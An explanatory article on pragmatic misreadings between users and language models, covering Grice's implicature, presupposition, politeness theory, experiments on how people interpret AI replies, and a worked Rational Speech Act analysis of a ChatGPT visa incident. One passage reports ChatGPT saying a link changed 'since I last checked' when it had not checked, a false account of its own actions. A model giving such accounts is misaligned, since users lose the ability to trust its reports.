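# Pragmatic misreadings between users and language models

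## What is a pragmatic misreading?

A pragmatic misreading occurs when a hearer understands a speaker's words but takes the speaker to mean, assume or request something the speaker did not. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean by their words on a given occasion, beyond the dictionary meanings. For example, a guest who says the room is cold may be hoping that someone will shut the window. Most hosts will shut it, but occasionally a host will hear a complaint about the house instead.

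People now have conversations that look much like those between people with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce replies from very large amounts of text. A user can misread a model's reply, and a model can misread what a user wants. Philosophers and linguists developed the concepts for describing these misreadings with only people in mind, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s.

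### Implicature

Most accounts start from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that talk is normally a joint effort with some shared purpose, and that each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose calls for at that point. Grice named this the cooperative principle. Under it come more specific expectations, the maxims, in four categories, and Grice compared each with what people expect of a partner in some practical job:

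- **Quantity.** Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.
- **Quality.** Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation.** Be relevant. A cook in the middle of mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.
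- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make it plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

The maxims matter because hearers use them to interpret what speakers say. In Grice's best-known example, a driver standing by a stopped car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. She doesn't mention opening hours or fuel, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut. The driver therefore concludes that she believes it is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. That conclusion is an implicature, which is something a hearer infers that a speaker means beyond what the words literally say.

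Grice set out the reasoning as a general pattern. The speaker has said one thing, *p*. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating, and she could not be cooperating unless she thought some further thing, *q*. She knows that the hearer can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking *q*. So she intends him to think *q*, or is at least willing to let him. The hearer needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and some background knowledge, and he has to suppose that the speaker is aware of all this too. If the driver takes the passer-by for a local when she is a visitor who happened to notice a sign that morning, he may reason soundly at every step and still find the garage locked.

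Indirect answers of this sort are common. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". Most English speakers would easily infer that the milk has run out and that the second person will buy more. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, cite a 1997 estimate that implicatures and indirect answers occur in 27% of question-and-answer exchanges. They add that people used to human conversation will probably rely on a chatbot to understand their implicatures too, without deciding to.

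Hearers also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than the question requires, but the companion has no reason to be unhelpful, so he probably does not know the town. In another example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The tutor knows the pupil well, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. The reader concludes that the tutor thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down.

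A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open", which leaves the driver with no ground for his conclusion. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, yet a speaker can go on to say that all of them do. A logical consequence can't be cancelled this way. If someone says that the garage is round the corner and then denies that there is a garage, she contradicts herself.

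Grice pointed out that a true statement can carry a false implicature, and this affects how people judge the speaker. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, a man asks a woman whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she may be guilty of misleading him, though not of lying. She may also have misled him by accident, for example if she was complaining about her evening and forgot that he would take her answer as a no.

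Grice's scheme is known to explain implicatures after the fact much better than it predicts them. In the usual derivation for "Some athletes smoke", the speaker could have made the stronger statement that all athletes smoke, and Quantity would have required it if it were true, so she must think it is not true. But "several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" are also stronger statements, and no one takes the speaker to be denying those. The derivation also gives different kinds of result in cases that look alike. The companion who says "somewhere in the South of France" conveys that he does not know more, whereas the speaker who says "some athletes" usually conveys that more would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this difference as an unsolved problem. It also notes that many speakers are not cooperating, such as a defendant who tells the court, "I took my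 mother to the hospital that day", and hopes that the jury will infer an alibi.

If the maxims do not fix what a speaker means, a hearer can reason competently from them and still reach a meaning the speaker did not intend. Competent readers also disagree with each other. Korde and Resnik found an exchange in a research dataset in which one person asks whether the other has found a new school for the children, and the other replies, "We're still shopping around". The dataset labeled the implied answer "yes", but Korde and Resnik read it as "no", which seems the more natural reading.

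### Presupposition and accommodation

An implicature is something the hearer adds to the statement, whereas a presupposition is something the utterance takes for granted. For example, "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that you once smoked. Particular words and constructions trigger presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry lists many of these, including "stop" and "continue", "know", clauses with "before" and "after", and descriptions that begin with "the", and it calls the list a small sample.

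The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the presupposition remains. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and so do "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" Only the original sentence asserts that the stockpiling is over. A speaker who makes the affirmative statement also can't cancel its presupposition as she could an implicature, which is why "He stopped smoking, though he never smoked" sounds odd.

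When a speaker presupposes (takes for granted) something the hearer did not already believe, the hearer usually accepts it without comment, and it becomes part of what the conversation assumes. This is called *accommodation*. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021) illustrates it with an apology, "my car wouldn't start this morning", made at a university in a big European city. Many of the staff there own no car, so the listener had no prior reason to assume that the speaker had one. He accepts it without objection, and the conversation goes on.

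That is harmless when the speaker is the authority on the matter, as people are about their own cars. It is riskier when the presupposition is false and the hearer is the one who could have known. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives an office example. One colleague asks another, "Why did you stop sending the weekly report?" The other never stopped, though the distribution list may have changed. A direct answer would have to give a reason for something that did not happen, so the second colleague disputes the assumption instead. This takes more effort than answering, and it means telling the other person that they have their facts wrong.

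### Indirect requests and politeness

People also do things with words, such as promising, warning, refusing and apologising. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic account of these speech acts in 1962. He distinguished the words someone utters, the act they perform in uttering them, and the effect on the listener. People can use the same words for different acts. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about ability, but it is usually an indirect request, which is a request made in the form of something else. A hearer who answers "yes" and stays seated has misunderstood it. A hearer can also mistake a real question for a request. A landlord who has just heard that the front door sticks may ask "Can you close the door?" only to find out whether it closes.

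Much of the reason for being indirect is politeness, and the standard theory of politeness is the one that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987. It is built around the notion of face, the self-image a person wants others to respect, which polite wording protects. A request presses on the other person's freedom, and a refusal or a criticism can suggest that the speaker thinks little of them. Brown and Levinson called such acts face-threatening and proposed that speakers size up the threat roughly like this:

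W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture takes the act to be. When someone asks an old friend to pass the salt, D, P and R are all close to zero, and "pass the salt" will do. When a new employee wants to ask a senior manager for a week off in the busy season, all three are high, and she may hint at the request by mentioning how long it has been since she saw her family. The heavier the act, the more indirect the wording tends to be. D, P and R have no units, and Brown and Levinson offered their sum as an approximation.

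The wording that protects face also makes the act harder to recognise, particularly if the two people have different expectations about how direct to be. In another of Abbaschian's constructed cases, a manager turns down a proposal with "That would be very difficult". A colleague who is used to blunter refusals takes this as a request for help and starts working on the obstacles, although the manager believes he has said no.

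### Common ground, grounding and repair

These inferences depend on what each party can assume the other knows. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share, such as two tennis players' assumption that they are both following the rules of tennis. It is not enough for each person to have the information. In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground. People maintain common ground through grounding, the signals and checks that establish that they have understood each other, such as nodding or reading a phone number back. Researchers have looked for equivalents in the logs of chats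 with models. When understanding fails, people use repair, a turn that corrects a misunderstanding or asks for a correction. In one recorded family conversation, a mother asks her daughter to "switch that off", meaning the television. The daughter thinks she means the oven alarm, and the mother corrects her in the next turn. A survey of twelve languages found that someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average, which suggests that conversation between people works as well as it does partly because they correct misunderstandings so often.

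### Telling a misreading from other failures

Language models make several kinds of mistakes, and an example helps to distinguish them. Late on a Sunday, a user asks a model whether there is a pharmacy near the station. She has run out of a medicine and wants to buy more that evening.

The model might name a real pharmacy but put it on the wrong street, which is a factual error. It might name a pharmacy that has never existed, which is a hallucination, meaning fluent content with no basis in fact. It might misinterpret an ambiguous word, taking "station" to mean the police station when the user meant the railway station. Or it might name a real pharmacy on the right street that closes on Sundays. The last case is the only one in which the model understands every word and gives a true answer, but the answer still doesn't help the user get her medicine, because it tells her where a pharmacy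 is when she was asking where she could buy something.

A working test for a pragmatic misreading is whether the reply would have been true and adequate if the other party had meant what the replier assumed. The reply about the closed pharmacy passes, because it would have served the user well if she had been making a map of local shops. The replies with the wrong street and the invented pharmacy fail, because they are false whatever she meant.

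The test does not rule out misreadings caused by an ambiguous word, however. A pharmacy by the police station would have been a fine answer for someone who had meant the police station. A second check uses Grice's observation that an implicature usually survives rewording. If a more exact word would have removed the problem, as "railway station" would have done for "station", the fault lay in the word. By contrast, a user who reads "Mill Street has a chemist's" instead of "there's a pharmacy on Mill Street" will still gather that she can go there now. The check works in most cases but not all, because implicatures that depend on Manner do change with the wording.

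When the user misreads the model, the test is whether what she concludes or does next would have been reasonable if the model's words had meant what she took them to mean. For example, a traveller who is truthfully told that she needs no visa meets this test if she concludes that she needs no travel authorisation of any kind. The user and the model can also misread each other in one exchange, as when the model takes the pharmacy question to be about location and the user then takes the answer to imply that the pharmacy is open.

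The definition is difficult to apply to a model because, for Grice, what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends, and whether language models have intentions is disputed. The definition can be applied without settling that question. When the speaker is a model, a misreading occurs when the user takes it to mean, assume or request something that it did not choose its words to convey, where "choose" means only that the model produced these words rather than others. It is still hard to find evidence of what a model's words were meant to convey. With people, Abbaschian requires something observable before attributing an intended meaning, such as a later correction or action, or the structure of the task. For a model, the nearest equivalent is probably its answer to a follow-up question. If the user asks whether the pharmacy is open and the model replies that it has no information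 about opening hours, there is little reason to think that its first answer was meant to convey that the pharmacy was open. This evidence is imperfect because the second reply is newly generated text, not a record of how the first was produced.

The definition also excludes disagreement and deception. A person who disagrees with a message has understood it and rejected it. When a speaker deceives a hearer by deliberately creating a false belief, the hearer has understood the message exactly as the speaker intended.

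### Generation, amplification and detection

Abbaschian's August 2026 paper is the most systematic recent attempt to put these ideas into one scheme. It draws on nine fields, from communication engineering to social psychology, and consolidates their many terms for communication failure into eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly generate a misunderstanding, two mainly amplify an existing one, and one governs whether anybody detects and repairs it. Pragmatic misreadings in the sense above correspond most closely to three of the generating mechanisms: mismatched presuppositions, a wrong inference about what the speaker implied, and a mistake about which act the speaker was performing. Overestimating common ground, which Abbaschian lists separately, often causes them. The amplifiers are the medium, such as text that removes tone of voice, and the habit of blaming an unclear message on a person's character.

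The scheme's definition of misunderstanding is broader than a pragmatic misreading, since it also covers ambiguous words and mistaken referents. In symbols, M is the meaning the speaker sought to communicate and M̂ the meaning the listener reconstructed, and a misunderstanding exists when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where d measures how far apart the two meanings are and τ is a threshold. Abbaschian sets the threshold by consequences: the gap counts once it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Whether anyone notices is a separate matter with a threshold of its own, which depends on how much evidence of trouble the conversation has produced. So a misunderstanding can be real and serious while neither party has any sign of it. Abbaschian treats this undetected case as the central one.

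A large misunderstanding often produces an obvious clash within a turn or two, but a smaller one can leave the conversation looking entirely normal. In Abbaschian's vignette of a hospital handover, one clinician reports "some abdominal discomfort", meaning moderate pain and a blood count that suggests internal bleeding. The other hears an ordinary description of a patient after surgery, and neither checks.

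The separation also matters when comparing systems. Suppose that one system produces ten misreadings in a hundred conversations and the parties catch eight, while a more fluent system produces six and the parties catch two. The second system leaves four misreadings uncaught, compared with two for the first, but an evaluation that counted only misreadings would score it as better. Abbaschian argues that better wording and better checking are not substitutes for each other, and that a single AI system could improve the wording while weakening the checks.

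Abbaschian's framework is a conceptual synthesis that estimates nothing from data, and Abbaschian describes it as not yet validated. Five of the paper's nine worked cases go undetected, but this does not show how often misreadings go undetected in general, because Abbaschian picked the cases to cover the mechanisms, constructed or stylised six of them, and coded all nine alone. The underlying evidence is about people, so the paper's claims about AI systems are extrapolations. The paper does identify a problem that any measurement will face. Researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding because someone corrects it, but an unnoticed misreading, one that neither the user nor the model detects during the conversation, leaves no correction to find.

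For conversations between users and models, then, two things need keeping apart: who misreads, and whether either party notices before the conversation ends.

| | Someone notices | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| **The user misreads the model** | The model names a pharmacy. The user asks, "So it's open now?", and the model replies that it has no opening hours. | The user takes the same answer to mean that the pharmacy is open, thanks the model and sets off. |
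| **The model misreads the user** | The user asks whether a paragraph is too long, as a polite way of asking for a shorter one. The model answers that the length is normal, and the user explains that she wanted it cut. | The model gives the same answer. The user takes it as a considered verdict and sends the paragraph as it stands. |

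## Do users read a model's words as they would a person's?

People applied some of the habits of human conversation to machines well before language models existed. In a 1999 study by Clifford Nass and colleagues, participants who had worked with a computer rated its performance higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a computer in another room or a paper questionnaire did. People also rate a person more kindly when that person is the one asking. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) points out that this politeness may be a reflex, and it does not require anyone to believe that the computer has a mind.

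People also find meaning in random replies. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told participants they were trying a new form of psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about personal matters and reflected on each reply before asking the next question. The replies were chosen at random, but participants still treated them as answers and often reported what they thought the therapist had meant.

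ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, found keywords in a user's message and inserted them into ready-made questions. Joseph Weizenbaum saw that some users treated it as an understanding listener even though they knew how it worked, and he called this delusional thinking. Garfinkel disagreed. He thought users were assuming that a reply had a point and then looking for it, as people do in every conversation.

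### Irony from an AI

Garfinkel's participants believed that a person was answering them. Rao, Wu and Cai used irony to test directly whether people interpret the same words differently when they are labelled as a machine's. An ironic speaker says something obviously false, and the hearer has to recognize that it was deliberate. Someone who reports eating fried chicken all day and hears "You ate so healthily!" has to decide whether the reply is a joke or a mistake.

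The 59 participants, all native Mandarin speakers, read short written exchanges in which one party made a statement and the other replied. Thirty believed that both parties were people, and 29 believed that the replies came from an AI companion. Each participant read 40 exchanges in which the reply contradicted the statement and 40 in which it fitted, such as the same compliment after a day of eating salad. The rest were neutral. Participants then reread the test exchanges and picked an explanation for each reply that did not fit.

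| Explanation chosen | Replies labelled AI | Replies labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 | 842 |
| Misunderstanding of the statement | 455 | 177 |
| Politeness | 40 | 102 |

Misunderstanding therefore accounts for roughly 39% of the contradictory replies in the AI condition and 15% in the human one. Irony was still the most common explanation in both conditions. The difference in politeness was too uncertain to rely on. When participants saw irony, they were about as likely to call it humorous rather than sarcastic under either label.

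Rao and colleagues describe this result as a partial intentional stance. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by what someone believes and wants. They call it partial because the results fell between two extremes. Participants who took the stance fully towards the AI would have seen irony as often as they did with a person, and those who did not take it at all would have put most of the replies down to error.

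The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp while participants read the key adjective ("healthily" in the example). They compared the response to ironic replies with the response to literal ones in three time windows:

- **150 to 300 milliseconds (the P200).** Researchers associate this response with first noticing that something does not fit. The gap between ironic and literal replies was 0.21 microvolts in the AI condition and 0.50 in the human one.
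- **300 to 450 milliseconds (the P300).** This response is associated with surprise at a rare event, and it did not differ reliably between the conditions.
- **450 to 900 milliseconds (the P600).** This response is associated with the work of reinterpreting a remark that makes no sense literally. The gap was 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the human.

Rao and colleagues conclude that people put less effort into recovering an intended meaning when they think an AI is speaking. The explanations participants chose support this more firmly than the brain data do. Within the AI condition, people who rated AI as more trustworthy also showed a smaller P600 effect, which the researchers interpret as easier comprehension. But when they compare conditions, they interpret a smaller effect as less inference. The size of the effect alone can't show which interpretation is right. The statistical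 analysis also treats readings from 62 electrodes as separate observations and does not let the irony effect vary from person to person, which probably makes the differences look more certain than data from 59 people justify.

Caution is also warranted because participants read someone else's conversation, the researchers wrote the dialogues, and nobody measured participants' familiarity with AI systems. An older study found that people rated irony from a simple computer program as about as intentional as irony from a person. Rao and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated systems make people think harder about whether there is a mind behind the words, but the two studies also differed in language and design.

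Participants who chose "misunderstanding" still assumed that the AI had tried to give a sincere and relevant reply and had failed. The AI label made people less willing to see a deliberate falsehood, but most implicatures do not involve one. When Grice's passer-by mentions the garage, she says something true and apparently helpful, and the driver only has to assume that she is being relevant. The irony experiment therefore gives little reason to think that users will be slower to assume a pharmacy is open when a model mentions it than when a person does.

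### Beliefs about the speaker

People adjust their inferences to human speakers too. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people who heard "pick up the tall cup" looked at the tall cup sooner if there was a short one beside it, since "tall" would otherwise be pointless. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said the speaker had a language and social impairment and she also misnamed objects during the session. Listeners apparently stopped assuming that she had chosen "tall" for a reason.

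Similar adjustments occur when a speaker gives too little information. In another study, participants thought that true but oddly weak sentences, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", made more sense when they believed the writer was not a native speaker of English. In a related experiment, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native.

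Wu and Cai express this kind of reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

Here m is a message the speaker might have in mind and u is what she said. P(m) is how likely she is to mean m, judged before she speaks, and P(u | m) is how likely she is to say u if she means m. The hearer favours the message with the highest product of these two probabilities.

How strongly "some of the files arrived" implies that others are missing depends on how carefully the speaker chooses her words. In an invented example, suppose it was equally likely beforehand that all the files had arrived or only some of them. If a careful colleague says "some" in 90% of cases where only some arrived and in 5% of cases where all did, her report makes the odds 18 to 1 that files are missing. If a careless colleague says "some" just as often when only some arrived, but also in 45% of cases where all did, the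 odds are only 2 to 1.

Users' beliefs about a model's language therefore matter a great deal. In older experiments, people reused a computer's words more often when they thought it was a basic system, as they do with children and foreigners. Wu and Cai expect this habit to weaken with language models because people do not generally regard them as poor users of language, and the little recent evidence supports this. Rao and colleagues earlier found that when readers attributed a text to a language model, their brains responded less to nonsensical content but more to grammatical errors. Readers seem to expect a model to be unreliable about facts but to write grammatically.

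If users believe a model uses language reliably but knows little, they may give its exact wording at least as much weight as a person's. In Wu and Cai's scheme, believing that a partner uses language reliably sharpens P(u | m), the probability of an utterance given a meaning, so the choice of words is more informative. Believing that the partner knows little flattens P(m), the prior over meanings, so the hearer has less besides the words to infer the meaning from. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction of their scheme on implicatures from AI speakers.

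### The missing test of "some"

The obvious test would use the inference from "some" to "not all", the best-studied implicature in experimental work. No published experiment appears to give people the same sentence with "some", attribute it to a person or to an AI, and measure how often they draw that inference. In their review *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, Wu and Cai (2026) call for research on AI speakers more generally. *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?* compares when Mandarin speakers and three models use the word, including when the full truth would embarrass someone. This comparison is relevant to whether readers should infer "not all" from a model's "some", but it doesn't measure how readers interpret the word.

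The test would be informative because the inference from "some" to "not all" rests on two assumptions about the speaker, which *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* separates. The first is that she is giving as much information as she can. If so, "some" shows that she does not believe "all", though she might not know whether it is true. To conclude that "all" is false, the hearer must also assume that she knows the facts. A reader could easily make the first assumption about a model and not the second.

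Linguists also disagree about whether the inference depends on the speaker. As *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It* explains, followers of Grice mostly think it involves reasoning about what the speaker knows and intends, while others treat it as part of the sentence's grammar. An AI label should make little difference if the inference is grammatical, but on the Gricean account it should matter to readers who doubt that the model knows the facts or is trying to be informative. An experiment could distinguish these accounts by varying both the label and how much the speaker has seen.

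### Conversational style and trust

Drawing an implicature usually involves trusting the speaker to be truthful, and the wording of a reply can raise that trust without making the reply more reliable. Liao and Sundar tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 477 participants (*Chat but Verify*, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026). Each participant used an AI assistant that gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some participants had no means of checking the reply, some saw a warning cue, some had to use a verification tool, and some could choose whether to use it.

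People trusted an assistant more when its style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people relying less on what they call the negative machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotion.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that participants believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared list. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Nearly half the participants checked the information when they had the option. The warning icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button.

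People who choose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is a better test of the effect of checking. Participants also had no stake in the answer and saw only one exchange. Someone with cancer who had talked to the same assistant for weeks might trust it more or check everything it said.

Liao and Sundar's experiment measured belief in explicit false statements, not whether users drew implicatures. It still bears on the conditions for drawing them. A user who sees a model as a pattern-matching machine has some reason to stop at the literal words. If a friendly style makes users think of this less, they may also become readier to assume that the model had a reason for leaving something out or choosing a particular word, though the experiment did not measure this.

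### Can a model implicate anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether users are right to draw such inferences. On what might be called the intention view, a model cannot implicate anything, because Grice's account requires a speaker with intentions. If a language model has none, a user who reasons "it must mean that the pharmacy is open" is relying on a false premise.

Three papers from 2024 question whether language models can perform speech acts. Reto Gubelmann argued, on Kantian and pragmatist grounds, that they cannot yet perform them. Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale argued that models lack illocution, Austin's term for the speech act itself. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne placed chatbots at "the edge of assertion". In 2023, the philosopher Strasser had proposed an "AI-stance" for dealing with machines that are more than tools but less than full intentional agents.

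One of the chat logs that Erdal analysed shows what the intention view is worried about. A user asked ChatGPT for a link to a laptop's driver page, received several wrong ones, and complained, calling it both a "robot" and "mister". The model apologised and said that the link might have changed "since I last checked". This presupposes that it had checked the link before, which it had not. Erdal calls such replies performative accountability, because they take the form of an explanation without any memory or motive behind them. (A current model that can search the web may really have checked, so the same words can now be true.)

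The alternative might be called the reliability view. It holds that the user's inference is justified if the model's outputs follow the pattern that a cooperative speaker's would, whatever is or isn't going on inside the model. Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, supplies some of the groundwork by arguing that theories built around human communicators suit language models badly, and that a probabilistic theory called the Rational Speech Act framework suits them better. In that framework a speaker chooses words according to

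P(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log P(m | u) − C(u)])

where P(m | u) on the right is the chance that an imagined literal-minded listener would recover the message from the words, C(u) is the effort of producing them, and α is how strongly the speaker favours the most useful option. Nothing in the formula requires an intention. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and raters tend to prefer replies that are relevant and informative, so a trained model might well come to approximate this pattern.

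The two views can be reconciled, because one is about what the model means and the other is about what the user has reason to believe. A fuel gauge intends nothing, yet a driver whose gauge reads empty is right to look for a petrol station. So even if the intention view is correct and models implicate nothing, users are right to draw conclusions from what models write as long as the outputs track the facts.

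A user can safely infer a fact from a model's output only if the output depends on that fact, and training for generally helpful replies does not guarantee that it does. Suppose a model runs a set of software tests and reports that some of them passed. If it reliably writes "all" when all of them pass, the user can safely conclude that some failed. But suppose a model names a pharmacy without any information about opening hours. The model would name the same pharmacy whether or not it was open, so the answer gives the user no evidence that it is open tonight. Both answers can be fluent and relevant, and a user may find it hard to tell which kind she has received.

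The experiments raise some difficulties for both views. In the irony study, the researchers wrote every reply themselves and meant the contradictory ones to be ironic, so participants who blamed the AI for misunderstanding were wrong about the people who had actually written the replies. The participants' answers show what people believe about AI speakers, but not whether those beliefs are correct. If a model had produced the lines, the majority who saw irony would be mistaken on the intention view, but on the reliability view, whether they were mistaken would depend on whether that model tends to write such lines as jokes.

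Participants found Garfinkel's random replies meaningful, even though the replies had no intention or reliable pattern behind them. This is a harder case for the view that users' sense of being understood shows that their inferences are sound. The Penn State experiment raises a related difficulty for the reliability view. People trusted the ginger claim more when it was worded conversationally, though it was equally false in either style. Even if some inferences from a model's wording are justified, users may draw them because of cues unrelated to what justifies them.

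There is also evidence that people can learn which inferences a speaker supports. In one experiment that Wu and Cai review, listeners heard one speaker say "click on the big cake" when there were two cakes and another say only "click on the cake". They later attributed new vague instructions to the second speaker, which suggests they had learned how informative each speaker was, not just a habit of wording. Users might learn a model's habits in the same way. But the listeners could see both cakes, whereas a user who asks about a pharmacy usually can't see whether it is open.

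## What do users conclude from what an answer leaves out?

In August 2025, airline staff turned away a Spanish couple, Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid, from a flight to Puerto Rico, where they planned to see a Bad Bunny concert. Caldass said in a TikTok video that she always does her research, but that this time she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, "and it said no". Kuner (2025), in *Don’t trust ChatGPT*, points out that this answer was true. Spanish citizens can visit Puerto Rico without a visa, but they need an ESTA, which the couple did not have.

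The United States requires most people who visit without a visa to get clearance through the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA). According to the U.S. State Department's *Visa Waiver Program* page, most citizens of participating countries can stay for up to 90 days without a visa, but they must have an approved ESTA before they travel. Puerto Rico, a U.S. territory, follows the same rules, and the tourism site Discover Puerto Rico lists Spain among the countries whose travellers need an ESTA.

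The story is based on what Caldass said afterwards. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports her saying that ChatGPT had told them they did not need a visa and had failed to warn them about the ESTA. Neither news report quotes her question or the full reply. If the reply mentioned the ESTA further down and she missed it, she did not draw a false conclusion from an omission. But if her account is right, she went to the airport believing that she needed no other travel authorization, although ChatGPT had never said so.

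### From "no visa" to "nothing needed"

Caldass did not describe her reasoning, but Grice's maxims suggest how it probably went:

1. I am asking about a visa because I want to know what we have to arrange before we fly.
2. ChatGPT has answered directly, so by Relation its answer should bear on that purpose.
3. By Quantity, an answer meant for that purpose would mention any other permit we could not board without.
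4. ChatGPT seems to know the entry rules, so it would know about such a permit.
5. It has mentioned none, so there is none.

This reasoning would have worked with a travel agent. With ChatGPT, it failed at steps 2 and 3, because the reply addressed only whether the couple needed a visa. Step 4 was probably true of ChatGPT too, since the ESTA rule is widely published and the model could very likely have stated it if she had asked. If a model names a pharmacy without knowing its opening hours, the reasoning fails at step 4 instead.

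Step 4 also explains why she concluded that there was no other permit, rather than that ChatGPT didn't know of one. The vague answer "somewhere in the South of France" suggested that the speaker didn't know the exact place, but a user who thinks a model knows the rules will take a similar omission as information about the rules.

Some commenters on the video thought the couple had phrased their question badly, and they may be right. If Caldass used "visa" loosely, for any permission to enter, then the misunderstanding began when ChatGPT took the word in its narrow sense. But someone who has never heard of an ESTA can't ask about it by name, and may well ask about a visa because she is unsure what else there is. Rewording the reply would not have helped much, since "Spanish citizens can enter without a visa" invites the same conclusion as "no".

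Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, had a similar experience, but in his case ChatGPT's answer was false. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that ChatGPT told Pollard he did not need a visa for Chile. He did need one, and he missed the conference he had planned to attend. He could have caught the error by looking up that claim. If Caldass had looked up whether Spanish citizens need a visa for Puerto Rico, she would have found that ChatGPT was right. She might have seen the ESTA requirement on the same page, but only by reading beyond the claim she was checking.

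### How much should "no visa" tell her?

The Rational Speech Act framework also gives a way to calculate how strongly a listener should draw this kind of conclusion. It has three parts:

- **The literal listener** takes a reply at face value and rules out only the situations in which it would be false.
- **The speaker** knows the true situation and tends to choose the reply that would best lead the literal listener to it. As before, α (the speaker's rationality) sets how strong this tendency is.
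- **The pragmatic listener** hears the reply and works backwards, using Bayes' rule, to the situation in which such a speaker would have been likely to choose it.

Suppose the couple need either nothing or an ESTA, and that both are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that there are only two possible replies, "no visa" and "no visa, but an ESTA", and that the longer one takes the speaker no extra effort.

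The literal listener who hears "No visa" still assigns each situation a probability of 0.5, because the answer is true in both. "No visa, but an ESTA" is true in only one of them, so the literal listener who hears it becomes certain which situation holds.

If the couple need nothing, the speaker has only one true reply and says "no visa" every time. If they need an ESTA, both replies are true, and the speaker chooses between them in proportion to 0.5^α for "no visa" and 1^α for the longer reply. Let q be the chance of hearing only "no visa" in that case:

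q = 0.5^α / (0.5^α + 1)

When α is 1, q is 1/3. When α is 4, q drops to 1/17, because a more rational speaker seldom picks the less helpful reply. Since the two situations started out equally likely, the pragmatic listener who hears "no visa" concludes:

P(nothing needed | "no visa") = 1 / (1 + q)

This is 0.75 when α is 1 and about 0.94 when α is 4, so a listener concludes more from what the speaker did not say when she believes the speaker is more helpful.

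Now suppose that the answerer addresses only the literal question. It replies "no visa" whether or not the couple need an ESTA, so q is 1 and the user's probability that she can board should stay at 0.5. If she assumes a speaker with α at 4, she will instead be 94% sure that she can board.

She might reasonably be unsure whether ChatGPT volunteers such things (with α at 4) or sticks to the question. If she thinks the two are equally likely, q is about 0.53, and she should be about 65% sure that nothing else is needed. That is probably enough doubt to make most people check before going to an airport.

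These figures depend heavily on which replies the calculation allows. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) explains that models of this sort need a list of the alternatives people are reasoning about, which researchers usually write by hand. If the speaker could also say "no visa, and nothing else", a plain "no visa" is equally uninformative whether or not an ESTA is needed, so the listener gives each case a probability of 0.5 whatever α is. Linguists call this the symmetry problem.

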